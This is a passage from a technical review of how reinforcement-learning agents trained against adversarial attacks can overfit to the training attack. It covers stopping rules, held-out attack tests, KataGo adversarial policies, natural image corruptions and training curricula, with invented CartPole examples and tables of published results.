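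A reasonable stopping rule has three conditions. First, any schedule for ε must have finished, and any replay buffer must have replaced all its old records. Second, the interval for the slope must lie below zero in two successive windows that don't overlap. Third, the clean return must have fallen by an amount that matters in practice, such as 10% of its baseline. The invented agents have lost 104 of their 480 points, or 22%, but they have completed only one window, so they would train for six more checkpoints before the rule could stop them.

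Stopping training too early can make a working method look like a failure, while stopping too late usually wastes only computing time, because the experimenter can go back to a saved checkpoint. But the highest return among the checkpoints is partly due to luck, so the chosen checkpoint's final score should come from new episode seeds.

### Temporary dips in the 2021 checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues' results show why a stopping rule needs patience. They trained agents with memory against a learned attacker and penalized changes in the agents' actions. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes at five points in training.

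| Robot | Inputs | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Clean | 3,440 | 1,161 | 3,013 | 3,569 | 3,291 |
| Hopper | Robust Sarsa | 716 | 631 | 1,089 | 3,181 | 2,244 |
| Two-legged walker | Clean | 989 | 3,506 | 2,203 | 3,803 | 3,842 |
| Two-legged walker | Robust Sarsa | 882 | 1,744 | 739 | 2,550 | 3,239 |
| Four-legged walker | Clean | 2,634 | 4,532 | 5,007 | 5,127 | 5,393 |
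| Four-legged walker | Robust Sarsa | 216 | 1,903 | 3,040 | 3,040 | 4,136 |
| HalfCheetah runner | Clean | 4,525 | 5,567 | 5,955 | 5,956 | 6,300 |
| HalfCheetah runner | Robust Sarsa | 3,986 | 3,986 | 4,911 | 4,571 | 4,806 |

Between the first two checkpoints, the hopper lost two thirds of its clean return, and its return under Robust Sarsa also fell. By 80% of training, its clean return was higher than at the first checkpoint, and its return under Robust Sarsa had more than quadrupled. An experimenter who stopped at the second checkpoint would probably have concluded that training had failed.

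The policy was much worse on clean inputs at 40%, and the dip was too large to be explained by chance variation between test episodes. Single episodes had a standard deviation of 485, so the average of 50 had a standard error of about 69, and the fall was 2,279. A statistically significant drop across episodes shows that the policy has declined, but not that the decline will last.

The length of the run also mattered. Zhang and colleagues trained their ordinary hoppers for 2 million steps and those with a learned attacker for 5 million, because training with an attacker usually takes longer to settle. The 40% checkpoint of the longer run falls at about 2 million steps. An experimenter who trained both for 2 million steps to keep the comparison fair could have ended the adversarial run near its lowest point.

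The two-legged walker had a similar dip at 60%, when both its returns fell by more than a third, but it recovered by the next checkpoint. The other two robots' clean returns never fell. Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall trend as growing robustness, which is fair. The hopper's fitted slopes are also positive, at about 211 per checkpoint on clean inputs and 561 under Robust Sarsa.

Five points a million steps apart can't show why the dips occurred. They might reflect adaptation to a new version of the attacker, a cycle between agent and attacker, or ordinary instability in PPO. The attacker may also have learned too fast for the agent to keep up. The attacker's learning rate was three times the agent's for the hopper and the two-legged walker, and equal to it for the four-legged walker, which fits that explanation. But it was also three times the agent's for HalfCheetah, which had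 no dip in clean return, so the ratio alone doesn't explain the pattern.

Between the 80% checkpoint and the end of training, the hopper's return under Robust Sarsa fell from 3,181 to 2,244, and its clean return fell slightly. The earlier checkpoint looks better on these two measures, but it may have been equally weak against a learned attacker. That was the strongest attack on the finished hopper, cutting its return to 1,772, and Zhang and colleagues don't report it for the earlier checkpoint.

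This table leaves out the return under the training attack, so it can't separate overfitting from the other explanations. It follows only one agent per robot, the median agent, which Zhang and colleagues picked using four attacks. Robust Sarsa was one of those attacks, although it had no role in training. Under Robust Sarsa, the figures for the four-legged walker at 60% and 80% are identical, including their standard deviations, and so are those for HalfCheetah at 20% and 40%. These matches are probably copying errors.

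### Declines that come from the training method

Li and colleagues also found falling curves in agents trained with a loss designed to make them robust. With two earlier methods, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN, clean and attacked returns both declined on the Atari game BankHeist. With RADIAL-DQN, the clean return declined on RoadRunner, most clearly around 0.5 million steps, long before ε reached its final value. Li and colleagues attribute the declines to the loss functions, which differ from the ordinary DQN loss and can lead the agent to learn worse actions. By the table of patterns, the joint decline on BankHeist also suggests a learning problem rather than overfitting to an attack.

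The agents were still useful after these declines. At the end of training in BankHeist, the WocaR-DQN agent earned 1,315 on clean inputs and 1,312 under attack, while the ordinary DQN earned 1,317 on clean inputs and 22 under attack. A curve can fall from its peak and still end far above the baseline, which is another reason to plot the baseline beside it.

The method that Li and colleagues propose, CAR-DQN, was more stable but also had occasional trouble. For each record in a training batch, it finds the perturbation within the budget that produces the largest temporal-difference error, and it gives the records with the largest errors more weight. In an appendix, Li and colleagues suggest several causes for the instability of these methods:

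- CAR-DQN uses one loss for both clean performance and robustness, so an unusual batch may push the weights in a bad direction.
- RADIAL-DQN used batches of 128 records, when the other methods used 16 or 32.
- WocaR-DQN may misjudge the worst case in some states, and its small batches of 16 could make the errors matter more.
- All three estimate the effect of perturbations with a cheap calculation that gives loose bounds, whereas SA-DQN uses tighter ones.

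The earlier conference version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), contains the same conjectures. They remain conjectures and don't fit together very well. Large batches are supposed to have hurt one method and small batches another. SA-DQN has the tighter bounds, yet it is one of the two methods whose returns fell on BankHeist. Li and colleagues found that batch size made little difference for CAR-DQN, but they compared only 16 and 32, so the result does not apply to batches of 128.

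There is better evidence that the weighting of records matters. When CAR-DQN used only the record with the largest error in each batch, it earned 25,160 on clean inputs in RoadRunner and 24,540 under attack. With moderate weighting and the same attack and budget, it earned 49,500 and 48,230. Li and colleagues think the weaker agent made too little use of its data. Its results are a clear example of low returns in both conditions that were not caused by fitting the attack.

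Li and colleagues also use "overfitting" in another sense. CAR-DQN can't minimise its true objective directly, so it minimises an approximation. Once the approximate loss is smaller than the possible gap between the two, reducing it further may make the true objective worse. They call this potential training overfitting. The agent would then have fitted the approximation rather than an attacker's habits. The loss would still be falling, so the experimenter would have to detect the problem from the clean and attacked returns.

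## Tests that confirm or rule out overfitting to the attack

A reward curve can suggest overfitting, but confirming it requires tests on a frozen policy. The experimenter stops all training, then removes the attack, changes its strength or replaces it, and measures the return each time. The experimenter must also run the same tests on an ordinarily trained policy, because a hard enough test lowers any agent's return.

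### Clean loss and the held-out gap

Two numbers summarise most of the results:

clean loss = ordinary agent's clean return − trained agent's clean return

held-out gap = trained agent's return under the training attack − its return under a held-out attack with the same budget

The table works both out for some invented CartPole agents.

| Agent | Clean | Training attack | Held-out attack | Clean loss | Held-out gap |
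|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 480 | 150 | 140 | – | 10 |
| Robust | 450 | 400 | 370 | 30 | 30 |
| Compensates blindly | 376 | 316 | 110 | 104 | 206 |
| Recognises the attack | 480 | 450 | 140 | 0 | 310 |
| Hardly reacts to its input | 250 | 245 | 240 | 230 | 5 |

The agent that compensates blindly has a clean loss of 480 − 376 = 104, or 22%, and a held-out gap of 316 − 110 = 206. The agent that recognises the attack has no clean loss, so its overfitting shows only in the gap. The unresponsive agent has a large clean loss and almost no gap, which suggests that worst-case training reduced its clean performance or that it failed to learn.

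A gap can also arise because the held-out attack is stronger. Subtracting the ordinary agent's gap corrects for this. That gap is only 10 here, so 196 of the blind compensator's 206 points remain. If the held-out attack had cut the ordinary agent's return to 20, its gap would have been 130 and only 76 points would remain. The correction fails if both attacks make the ordinary agent drop the pole immediately, because its return then can't fall any further under the stronger attack. Comparing the two attacks on the ordinary agent at a smaller ε avoids this problem.

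The ordinary agent needs as much training as the adversarially trained one. If adversarial training starts from a saved policy, the fairest comparison is a copy of that policy trained for the same number of extra steps without an attack. Otherwise the extra training may raise the adversarially trained agent's clean return and hide a loss that the attack caused.

The tests run roughly from cheap to expensive:

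| Test | Work needed | Result that suggests overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50 episodes | A clean loss along with a high attacked return |
| Training attack at other strengths | 50 episodes per strength | A return that peaks near the training strength |
| Different attack method, same ε | 50 episodes, with more computation per step | A larger held-out gap than the ordinary agent's |
| New attacker trained against the frozen policy | Often millions of steps per attacker | A larger held-out gap than the ordinary agent's |
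| Natural changes, such as blur or brightness | 50 episodes per change | A larger loss than the ordinary agent's |

Natural changes take little effort to test. These tests come last because the changes fall outside the limits set on the training attack, so a bad result has more than one explanation.

### No attack

Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, compared clean and attacked scores on Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which the agent fires engines to land a craft on a pad. Their attacker alters the agent's actions but not its observations. At every step, it uses the agent's current policy to find a bad pair of engine commands and moves the agent's commands towards them within a budget of 1. That budget allows a large change, since each command ranges from −1 to 1.

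They trained seven agents with each of two versions of the budget. The ℓ1 version limits the sum of the changes to the two commands and tends to put the whole change into one of them. The ℓ2 version limits the overall length of the change and spreads it more evenly.

| Agent | Clean score | Score under ℓ1 attack | Score under ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.21 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Trained with ℓ1 attack | 2.21 | 2.39 | not tested |
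| Trained with ℓ2 attack | 1.74 | not tested | 2.00 |

Both kinds of trained agent scored higher under attack than without it, which is a warning sign of overfitting. The ℓ2-trained agents also had a clean loss of 0.47, or 21%, so they fit the pattern of blind compensation. But the ℓ1-trained agents had no clean loss, and under attack they beat the ordinary agent's clean score. So a higher score under attack doesn't prove that adversarial training did harm.

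Tan and colleagues suggest that the perturbations led the ℓ1-trained agents to try more routes, including some better than any the ordinary agent had found. That would explain a high score under attack, but it should also have raised the clean score, unless the better routes depend on the perturbation. The difference of 0.18 may also be noise. The scores have standard deviations of about 0.5, so it would take about 63 test episodes in each condition for that difference to reach two standard errors. Tan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training sometimes improved performance without attacks, but the average clean score was tied in one comparison and lower in the other.

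Running the ℓ1-trained agents under the ℓ2 attack and the ℓ2-trained agents under the ℓ1 attack would have provided a held-out test and filled the two empty cells. This would have needed no further training.

*Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) reports a clean loss of similar size without the warning sign. A simulated robot drives to one goal after another while a learned attacker alters its actions to steer it somewhere else. Adversarial training raised the number of proper goals the robot reached under attack from 0.96 to 5.72 per episode. Without an attack, it fell from 11.5 to 9.44, a clean loss of 18%. This loss is small compared with the gain under attack, but an operator who expected few attacks might not accept it.

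Adversarial training can also improve an agent's clean return, making the clean loss negative. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) retrained ordinary agents with perturbed observations, using double DQN on CartPole and Mountain Car and DDPG on the simulated hopper and HalfCheetah. They report that the retrained agents earned higher returns than ordinary ones on the default version of each task, with no attack running.

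This improvement is evidence that training under attack doesn't necessarily harm clean play, but its strength is hard to judge. Pattanaik and colleagues averaged 100 episodes for each setting over four training seeds and showed the results as colour maps, without a table of returns. They state that both kinds of agent trained for the same number of steps, which would rule out extra practice as the explanation. But their appendix describes retraining an already trained network "for same amount of time steps", which could mean that the retrained agents had twice the practice in total.

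### The training attack at other strengths

A stronger attack should lower a policy's return at least as much as a weaker one. If the return rises as the attack gets stronger, the policy has probably come to depend on the attack.

Suppose a fixed attacker always adds 0.03 radians to the pole angle that a CartPole agent sees, and the agent has learned to subtract 0.03. At the training strength, its corrected angle is right. With no attack, the angle is off by 0.03; at half strength, by 0.015; and at double strength, by 0.03 in the other direction. The return should therefore peak at the training strength and fall on both sides, whereas an ordinary agent does best with no attack.

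Varying the attack probability p gives a similar test. In the left-right task, the policy that inverts every observation earns 10p and the obedient policy earns 10(1 − p):

| p in the test | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting policy | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Obedient policy | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The two curves slope in opposite directions, so they would be easy to tell apart even with noisy measurements. It is best to vary p and ε separately, because a policy may depend on only one of them. It is also best to include strengths below the training value, because in tests of only stronger attacks, the CartPole agent's return would fall as ε rises, just as an ordinary agent's does.

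Tan and colleagues' scores give two points on the curve of score against attack budget, at budgets of 0 and 1. Testing at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would show whether the score rises steadily with the budget, as it would if the agents relied on the attack. A flat curve with a little noise would be more reassuring.

Passing this test does not show that a policy can withstand other kinds of attack, since a policy that recognises some mark left by FGSM could withstand FGSM at many strengths.

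### A different attack method at the same ε

Tests of an agent trained with FGSM should also include an attack that searches for perturbations differently. Pattanaik and colleagues describe two that suit small tasks. FGSM makes the agent's preferred action less likely, but the agent may switch to one almost as good. The first of the two, a gradient attack, instead makes the action with the lowest Q-value more likely. It tries several step lengths and keeps the false observation that leads the agent to the worst action in the true state. The second, a sampling attack, applies the same criterion to random perturbations and needs no gradients.

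On CartPole and Mountain Car, both attacks did more damage than FGSM to ordinary double DQN agents. The sampling attack is a useful check for catastrophic overfitting, because a policy can't protect itself from this attack by making FGSM's gradients misleading. It works less well on images, where random changes to thousands of pixels rarely combine into a harmful pattern.

An agent trained under attack may have learned to value actions wrongly, and an attack that uses its Q-values will then target the wrong action. It is safer to use the Q-function of a good agent trained without attacks. In the left-right task, an attacker using that Q-function would leave the inverting policy's observations unchanged, and the policy would earn 0.

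The same ε can allow perturbations of different sizes. FGSM changes every input by ε, so with CartPole's four inputs the perturbation has Euclidean length 2ε. Pattanaik and colleagues limit that length to ε, so their perturbation is half as long. A fair comparison should give both methods the same set of permitted observations.

Zhang and colleagues had tested SA-DQN with PGD. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, attacked it with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest change that alters a network's decision. SA-DQN uses a penalty similar to RADIAL-DQN's, and a separate calculation can certify that no perturbation within the budget changes the agent's preferred action. Korkmaz found perturbations below the certified limit of 1/255 that changed the agent's action.

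A valid certificate for a game frame rules out any such perturbation of that frame. If the calculations are correct, the attack must have succeeded on frames that had no certificate. The result also concerns single decisions, and one changed action may not reduce the agent's return. It is a good reason to test with more than one method, but only a loss of return would establish overfitting.

Korkmaz also found that the smallest successful perturbations against SA-DQN had more of their energy in low spatial frequencies, meaning broad and gradual changes across the screen, than those against ordinary agents. In a second analysis, Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much Q-value the agent lost if its preferred action changed. Squaring Korkmaz's measure of spread gives PR₁, the effective number of pixels that matter. For Pong, it was about 2,480 of 7,056 pixels in the ordinary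 agent and about 4 in the SA-DQN agent. For BankHeist, it was about 1,475 and 24.

Korkmaz takes this as a sign that training removes some weaknesses and creates others. But the highly concentrated pixel map could also mean that almost no single pixel can mislead the agent, since a pixel scores zero if removing it leaves the agent's action unchanged. To distinguish these explanations, we would need the total loss over all pixels as well as its spread.

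### A new attacker trained against the frozen policy

The strongest of these tests is to train a new attacker from scratch against the finished policy. The attacker can find weaknesses that no standard method tests for. A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, since the attacker may have learned badly. The experimenter should therefore train several attackers, report the most damaging one, and train the same number against an ordinary policy to check that the method works.

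Lee and colleagues took five robots that an attacker had already learned to misdirect, retrained each against a fixed attacker, and then trained new attackers against the retrained robots. The new attackers had difficulty misdirecting the three robots that had become robust during retraining. The other two had not become robust and remained vulnerable.

None of the five robots overfitted to the training attack. The three robust robots had trained against a fixed attacker, but they also withstood attackers that weren't used in training. The other two did badly even under the training attack because they had failed to learn. Lee and colleagues suggest that the attack was too strong to leave them a useful signal. Agents that began adversarial training with untrained weights failed as well.

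The robust robots had learned to send far more commands at the limits of the permitted range, such as full speed forward. Across 20 seeds of a similar task, ordinary policies that did this more often were also harder to misdirect. This is presumably because a command already at its limit can be pushed in only one direction, which weakens any attacker that adds to the agent's actions. Constant switching between extremes also wears out the parts of a real machine, and the return doesn't measure that wear.

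#### New attackers against Go programs

The most thorough tests of this kind come from the board game Go. The attackers are opponents who make legal moves, and the defending program always sees the true board, so there is no perturbation budget ε. The results are therefore evidence about overfitting to an attacker, but not about observation attacks in particular.

The target was KataGo, a program that plays far above human level and learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses each move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. This "cyclic" attacker loses to amateur players, but it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096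 visits.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the updated networks could beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against them. In their main result, further training raised the original attacker's win rate against a defended network from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computation used for the defence.

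Tseng and colleagues also tried a more demanding defence with nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the defender. The defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The table shows how several attackers did against networks from both defences.

| Defending network | Attacker | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
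|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separate new attacker | 512 | 81% |
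| After nine rounds | Same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*. The "gift" attacker found a different weakness. KataGo gives up two stones, then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The other attackers all used rings of stones, which differed in size and shape in ways that humans found minor.

With enough search, the defender in each round usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, but it still lost to slightly different rings. This held-out gap was large even though the attacker changed from round to round. The defence did help at 4,096 visits, where the separate new attacker won 4% of its games, compared with the original attacker's 97% against the undefended network. It gave no such benefit at 256 visits, where the new attacker reached a 60% win rate with less computation than the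 original had needed.

The robots and KataGo may differ because they learned different kinds of defence. The robots give commands at the limit, which weakens every attacker that works by adding to those commands, whereas KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular shapes on the board. A test with a known attacker can't distinguish these defences, because both would do well.

Later work has changed the network's design. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A retrained attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs. On 24 recorded games from the original cyclic attacker, their measure of the attack's chance of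 success fell from 70.44% with a purely convolutional network to 23.91% with the combined one. Both networks had learned from human games without adversarial training, so the improvement doesn't come from fitting to the attack. But recorded games test only the known attack, and Tseng and colleagues' results show that resisting a known attack is little evidence of resisting a new one. The 2025 version of their paper concludes, as the first did, that none of the three defences withstood attackers that adapted to them.

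### Natural changes

An agent may resist deliberate attacks and still fail when the screen is slightly brighter or blurred. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL. It measured impact, the drop in score divided by the largest drop the game allows, where 0 is no effect and 1 is complete collapse. Each result was averaged over ten runs.

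| Change | BankHeist, SA-DQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | BankHeist, ordinary | Pong, SA-DQN | Pong, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Change of perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
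| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures don't support Korkmaz's conclusion that adversarially trained agents are less robust to natural changes than ordinary ones. Most of the changes ruined the performance of all three agents, so those results don't show which agent is more robust. In the one case with a large difference, blur on BankHeist, the adversarially trained SA-DQN agent was hardly affected, while the ordinary agent lost almost all of its performance.

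Korkmaz supports the conclusion with a second experiment that varied the size of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness made the adversarially trained agents' performance collapse but had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the settings suggest, the smallest shift is about 1% of the range. Korkmaz reports that the adversarially trained agents also did worse than the ordinary one over a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression artefacts.

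The brightness result is consistent with SA-DQN's certificates, which cover changes of up to one step on that scale, because the shift was 3.1 at every pixel. A uniform shift also fits Korkmaz's earlier finding that SA-DQN's weaknesses lie at low spatial frequencies. The same explanation would account for the resistance to blur, which mainly removes fine detail, but not for the effect of compression, which also removes fine detail and ruined the SA-DQN agents in both games.

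The agents became robust to one type of change and more fragile to another, but it would be a stretch to call this overfitting to an attacker. SA-DQN and RADIAL penalise sensitivity to every perturbation within a budget, so the agent has no particular attacker's patterns to learn. These experiments do not show whether agents trained directly on FGSM perturbations have the same weakness.

Pattanaik and colleagues found the opposite effect when they changed the physics. After adversarial training at the default settings, their agents did better than ordinary ones over a wide range of conditions, including different cart masses and pole lengths in CartPole. The evidence therefore doesn't support a single conclusion about all natural changes, and Korkmaz's claim that adversarial training fails to provide robustness goes too far. No one seems to have published a reply to the brightness experiment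 or repeated it independently.

Anyone repeating the experiment would need to choose the size of each change carefully. For example, they could increase the brightness until the ordinary agent lost about a third of its return, then apply the same increase to the adversarially trained agent. That agent would then have room to score either higher or lower than the ordinary one.

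## Changing the training to prevent or undo the overfitting

An agent may overfit to its training attack because the attack comes too often, its strength never varies, the attacker is predictable, or the objective gives clean return no weight, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, making the attack less frequent by lowering p can help an agent that has begun to invert its observations, but it doesn't help one that recognises a marker, since that agent earns full reward at every p.

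### Frequency: lower p, clean episodes and gradual increases

The simplest change is to perturb fewer observations. In the left-right task this works once p falls below 0.5, because obeying then earns more reward than inverting. Keeping the attack the same but making some episodes entirely clean can have the same effect. If the attacker flips 80% of the observations in attacked episodes, fewer than half of all observations are false once more than three eighths of all episodes are clean, so an agent without memory then does best to obey.

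For an agent with memory, leaving whole episodes clean works better than leaving scattered steps clean. Suppose the attacker flips half of all observations. If the flips fall at random, the observations carry no information and every policy averages 5. If the attacker flips every observation in half the episodes and none in the rest, the agent can obey the first observation, then invert the others if obeying earned no reward. It then earns 10 in clean episodes and 9 in attacked ones. A policy that always obeys or always inverts still averages 5, so training rewards the agent for checking whether an attack is under way.

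Little of this advice has direct experimental support. Behzadan and Munir compared four constant values of p and tested neither clean episodes nor a schedule. The closest evidence comes from *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. Its algorithm, VALT-SOFT, trains a soft actor-critic (SAC) agent against an attacker derived from the agent's own value function. The researchers varied the share of training data collected under attack. The table gives the lowest return under eight kinds of attack for the median agent from eight training seeds.

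| Robot | Data collected under attack | Clean return | Lowest attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah runner | Ordinary SAC | 10,985 | −51 |
| HalfCheetah runner | 0% | 9,083 | 1,290 |
| HalfCheetah runner | 50% | 7,782 | 2,660 |
| HalfCheetah runner | 100% | 6,100 | 3,329 |
| Four-legged walker | Ordinary SAC | 6,583 | −1,953 |
| Four-legged walker | 0% | 6,062 | 40 |
| Four-legged walker | 50% | 6,719 | 2,757 |
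| Four-legged walker | 100% | 6,069 | 2,908 |

The runner's clean return fell with each increase in the share, but its worst return rose, so this looks like a tradeoff of worst-case training rather than overfitting. The walker got nearly all the benefit from raising the share to 50%. Going from 50% to 100% added 151 points to its lowest return, which is well within the noise of 20 test episodes.

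These shares control only how the agent collects data, so they are not quite values of p. VALT-SOFT assumes an attacker in every update, even when the share is 0%. Still, an even split is a sensible first setting. The researchers also chose it when they trained an SAC agent alongside a separately learned attacker, because training with a constant attacker made the agent too pessimistic to learn well, especially on the four-legged walker, and training without one made it too optimistic.

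There is less evidence for raising p gradually. The researchers mention that changing the attacked share linearly during training made VALT-SOFT more robust, particularly on the four-legged walker. They give no figures for this and left it for later work, since it adds a setting to tune for each task. With a replay buffer, the attacked share of the stored records lags behind p, because older records were collected when p was lower. If p rises from 0 to 0.4 over 200,000 steps and the buffer holds the latest 50,000 records, the average record is about 25,000 steps old, so the attacked share of the buffer trails p by about 0.05.

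All three changes add almost no computation, but they give the policy less training under attack, so the held-out return needs monitoring as well as the clean return.

### Strength: constant, random and reward-preserving attacks

Schott and colleagues warned about overfitting in their 2024 survey but gave no experimental evidence. Four of them later ran an experiment on attack strength in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They took a HalfCheetah agent already trained for 20 million steps with SAC and trained it for another 30 million under attack. Their attack shifts the observation in the direction that most reduces the estimated value of the agent's action. Its strength is the Euclidean length of that shift, so the values below aren't comparable with an ε that limits each number in the observation separately.

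They compared three ways of setting the attack's strength. The first used a constant value. The second drew a value uniformly at random between zero and a maximum. The third, a reward-preserving attack, adjusted the strength from state to state so that a good return always remained achievable.

Agents trained against attacks of one constant strength did well when tested at that strength, but lost much of that protection when the test attack was considerably weaker or stronger. Training with random strengths protected agents over a wider range. Training at a constant strength doesn't always cause this overfitting, since Kos and Song's Pong agent had withstood strengths it never trained on.

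The definition of a reward-preserving attack uses three quantities for each state s and action a. Q_clean(s, a) is the best return that any policy can achieve from there without an attack, Q_worst(s, a) is the best return achievable against the strongest permitted attacker, and Q_attack(s, a) is the best return achievable against the attack in question. The attack preserves a fraction α of the gap if

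Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α · [Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)]

An attack is reward-preserving for the whole task if this holds for every state and action. At α = 1 the attack must not reduce the achievable return at all, and at α = 0 any attack within the budget is allowed. If the clean value is 100 and the worst-case value is 20, an attack with α = 0.6 must leave a return of at least 68 achievable. The current agent's return may still fall sharply, because the condition applies to a policy that has adapted to the attack. The condition permits only weak perturbations where one false step is fatal, as on a narrow bridge, but permits strong ones where the agent can recover from a mistake, as on open ground.

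The value of α also sets how much clean return the agent should give up for safety. Suppose a fast route returns 100 on clean inputs and 20 in the worst case, while a safe route returns 90 and 40. If the attacker pushes both down to the permitted minimum, then at α = 0.6 the fast route is worth 68 and the safe one 70, so the agent should take the safe route. At α = 0.7 they are worth 76 and 75, so it should take the fast one. In general, the safe route is better when its worst-case advantage exceeds α/(1 − α) times its clean disadvantage.

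Nobody knows these values in a realistic task, so the researchers estimate them with neural networks called critics. At each step the procedure is:

1. One critic estimates the return with no attack and with a constant attack at the nominal maximum strength, 0.3. These two estimates and α give the minimum return that the attack must preserve.
2. A second critic estimates the return at 40 strengths, starting from 0.3 and shrinking by a quarter each time. The attacker takes the largest strength that meets the minimum.
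3. The attacker draws the actual strength from an exponential distribution with 99% of its probability below that value, capped at 0.5.
4. The training program keeps updating both critics as the agent changes.

The exponential draw makes most attacks mild. Before the cap, their average strength is about 22% of the largest acceptable value, though a few exceed that value. The estimates are for a copy of the agent that lags behind it, not for the best possible policy, so the definition's guarantee is approximate. If the critics become outdated, the chosen attacks can shrink to nothing or jump to the maximum, and the researchers warn that the agent may then lose its robustness or even its clean performance.

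Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across the tested attack strengths, and α = 0.6 did best. In the main comparison, the α = 0.6 agent beat agents trained with constant or random strengths, on clean inputs and under attack. In an appendix with two further attacks, agents trained for one strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength and worse at others. The researchers plot the returns but don't give numbers, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gain.

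This is the most direct evidence that a constant attack strength causes overfitting, but it comes from one robot and three training seeds per setting. The researchers tried three settings for their own method and one for the alternatives, which gave their method more chances of a good result by chance. In the main comparison, they varied the strength of the test attack but not its method, so an agent that had learned to recognise that attack method could have done well.

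An especially useful control would be an attacker that draws strengths from the same exponential distribution regardless of the state. If this worked equally well, the benefit would come from mixing mostly mild attacks with a few severe ones, and the extra critics would be unnecessary. Drawing strengths at random takes almost no extra computation, so it makes sense to try it before reward-preserving attacks.

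### Curricula that raise the budget

A curriculum starts with weak attacks and strengthens them as the agent improves. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, found that a steady increase in ε worked badly on Atari games. In their alternative, each level of ε begins from the best agent so far:

1. Train several copies of that agent at the next ε, for 4.5 million frames each.
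2. Test every copy with and without an attack, and keep the best.
3. Move up one level or, in the "skipping" version, go straight to the lowest ε that the new agent can't yet withstand.

The table compares this with training at a single ε and with a simple curriculum that trains one copy per level. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| Training | Pong, clean | Pong, ε = 20/255 | BankHeist, clean | BankHeist, ε = 10/255 | BankHeist, ε = 15/255 |
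|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ε | 20.8 | −20.8 | 1,271 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Simple curriculum | 21.0 | −21.0 | 1,311 | 1 | 0 |
| Best copy, every level | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1,285.5 | 988.5 | 250.5 |
| Best copy, skipping | 21.0 | 20.9 | 1,307.5 | 664 | 586.5 |

The first two methods kept almost all their clean return but gave no protection at these attack strengths. The figures for the simple curriculum come from the best agent during training, because the final agent performed extremely poorly.

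The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the "best copy" runs started from agents trained with RADIAL, which could already withstand ε = 3/255, while the other two started from ordinary agents. The "best copy" runs also used far more computation than the single-ε run. Going from 3/255 to 25/255 in steps of 1/255 takes 22 levels, or 99 million frames even with only one copy per level.

A second comparison removes the difference in starting agents. Wu and Vorobeychik ran two curricula from a RADIAL agent, using RADIAL's training loss. One trained a single copy per level, while the other trained up to three, repeating a level when the clean return was too low. On BankHeist at ε = 10/255, the return was 59.5 with one copy and 1,223.5 with up to three. On Pong at ε = 20/255, both curricula failed. Discarding bad runs can therefore raise the return a lot, but it doesn't always help.

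The method also gives clean inputs at least half the weight in the loss throughout training, which may be why clean returns held up so well. Its replay buffer holds only 50,000 records, compared with 200,000 in RADIAL, so perturbations computed for old versions of the agent soon drop out.

Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent's progress set the pace automatically. Their ε limits how far the environment's transition probabilities may shift, so it isn't an observation budget. With the symbols slightly changed, the update is

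new ε = ε + λ · [2w(ε_target − ε) − Cβ], with C = γ/(1 − γ)

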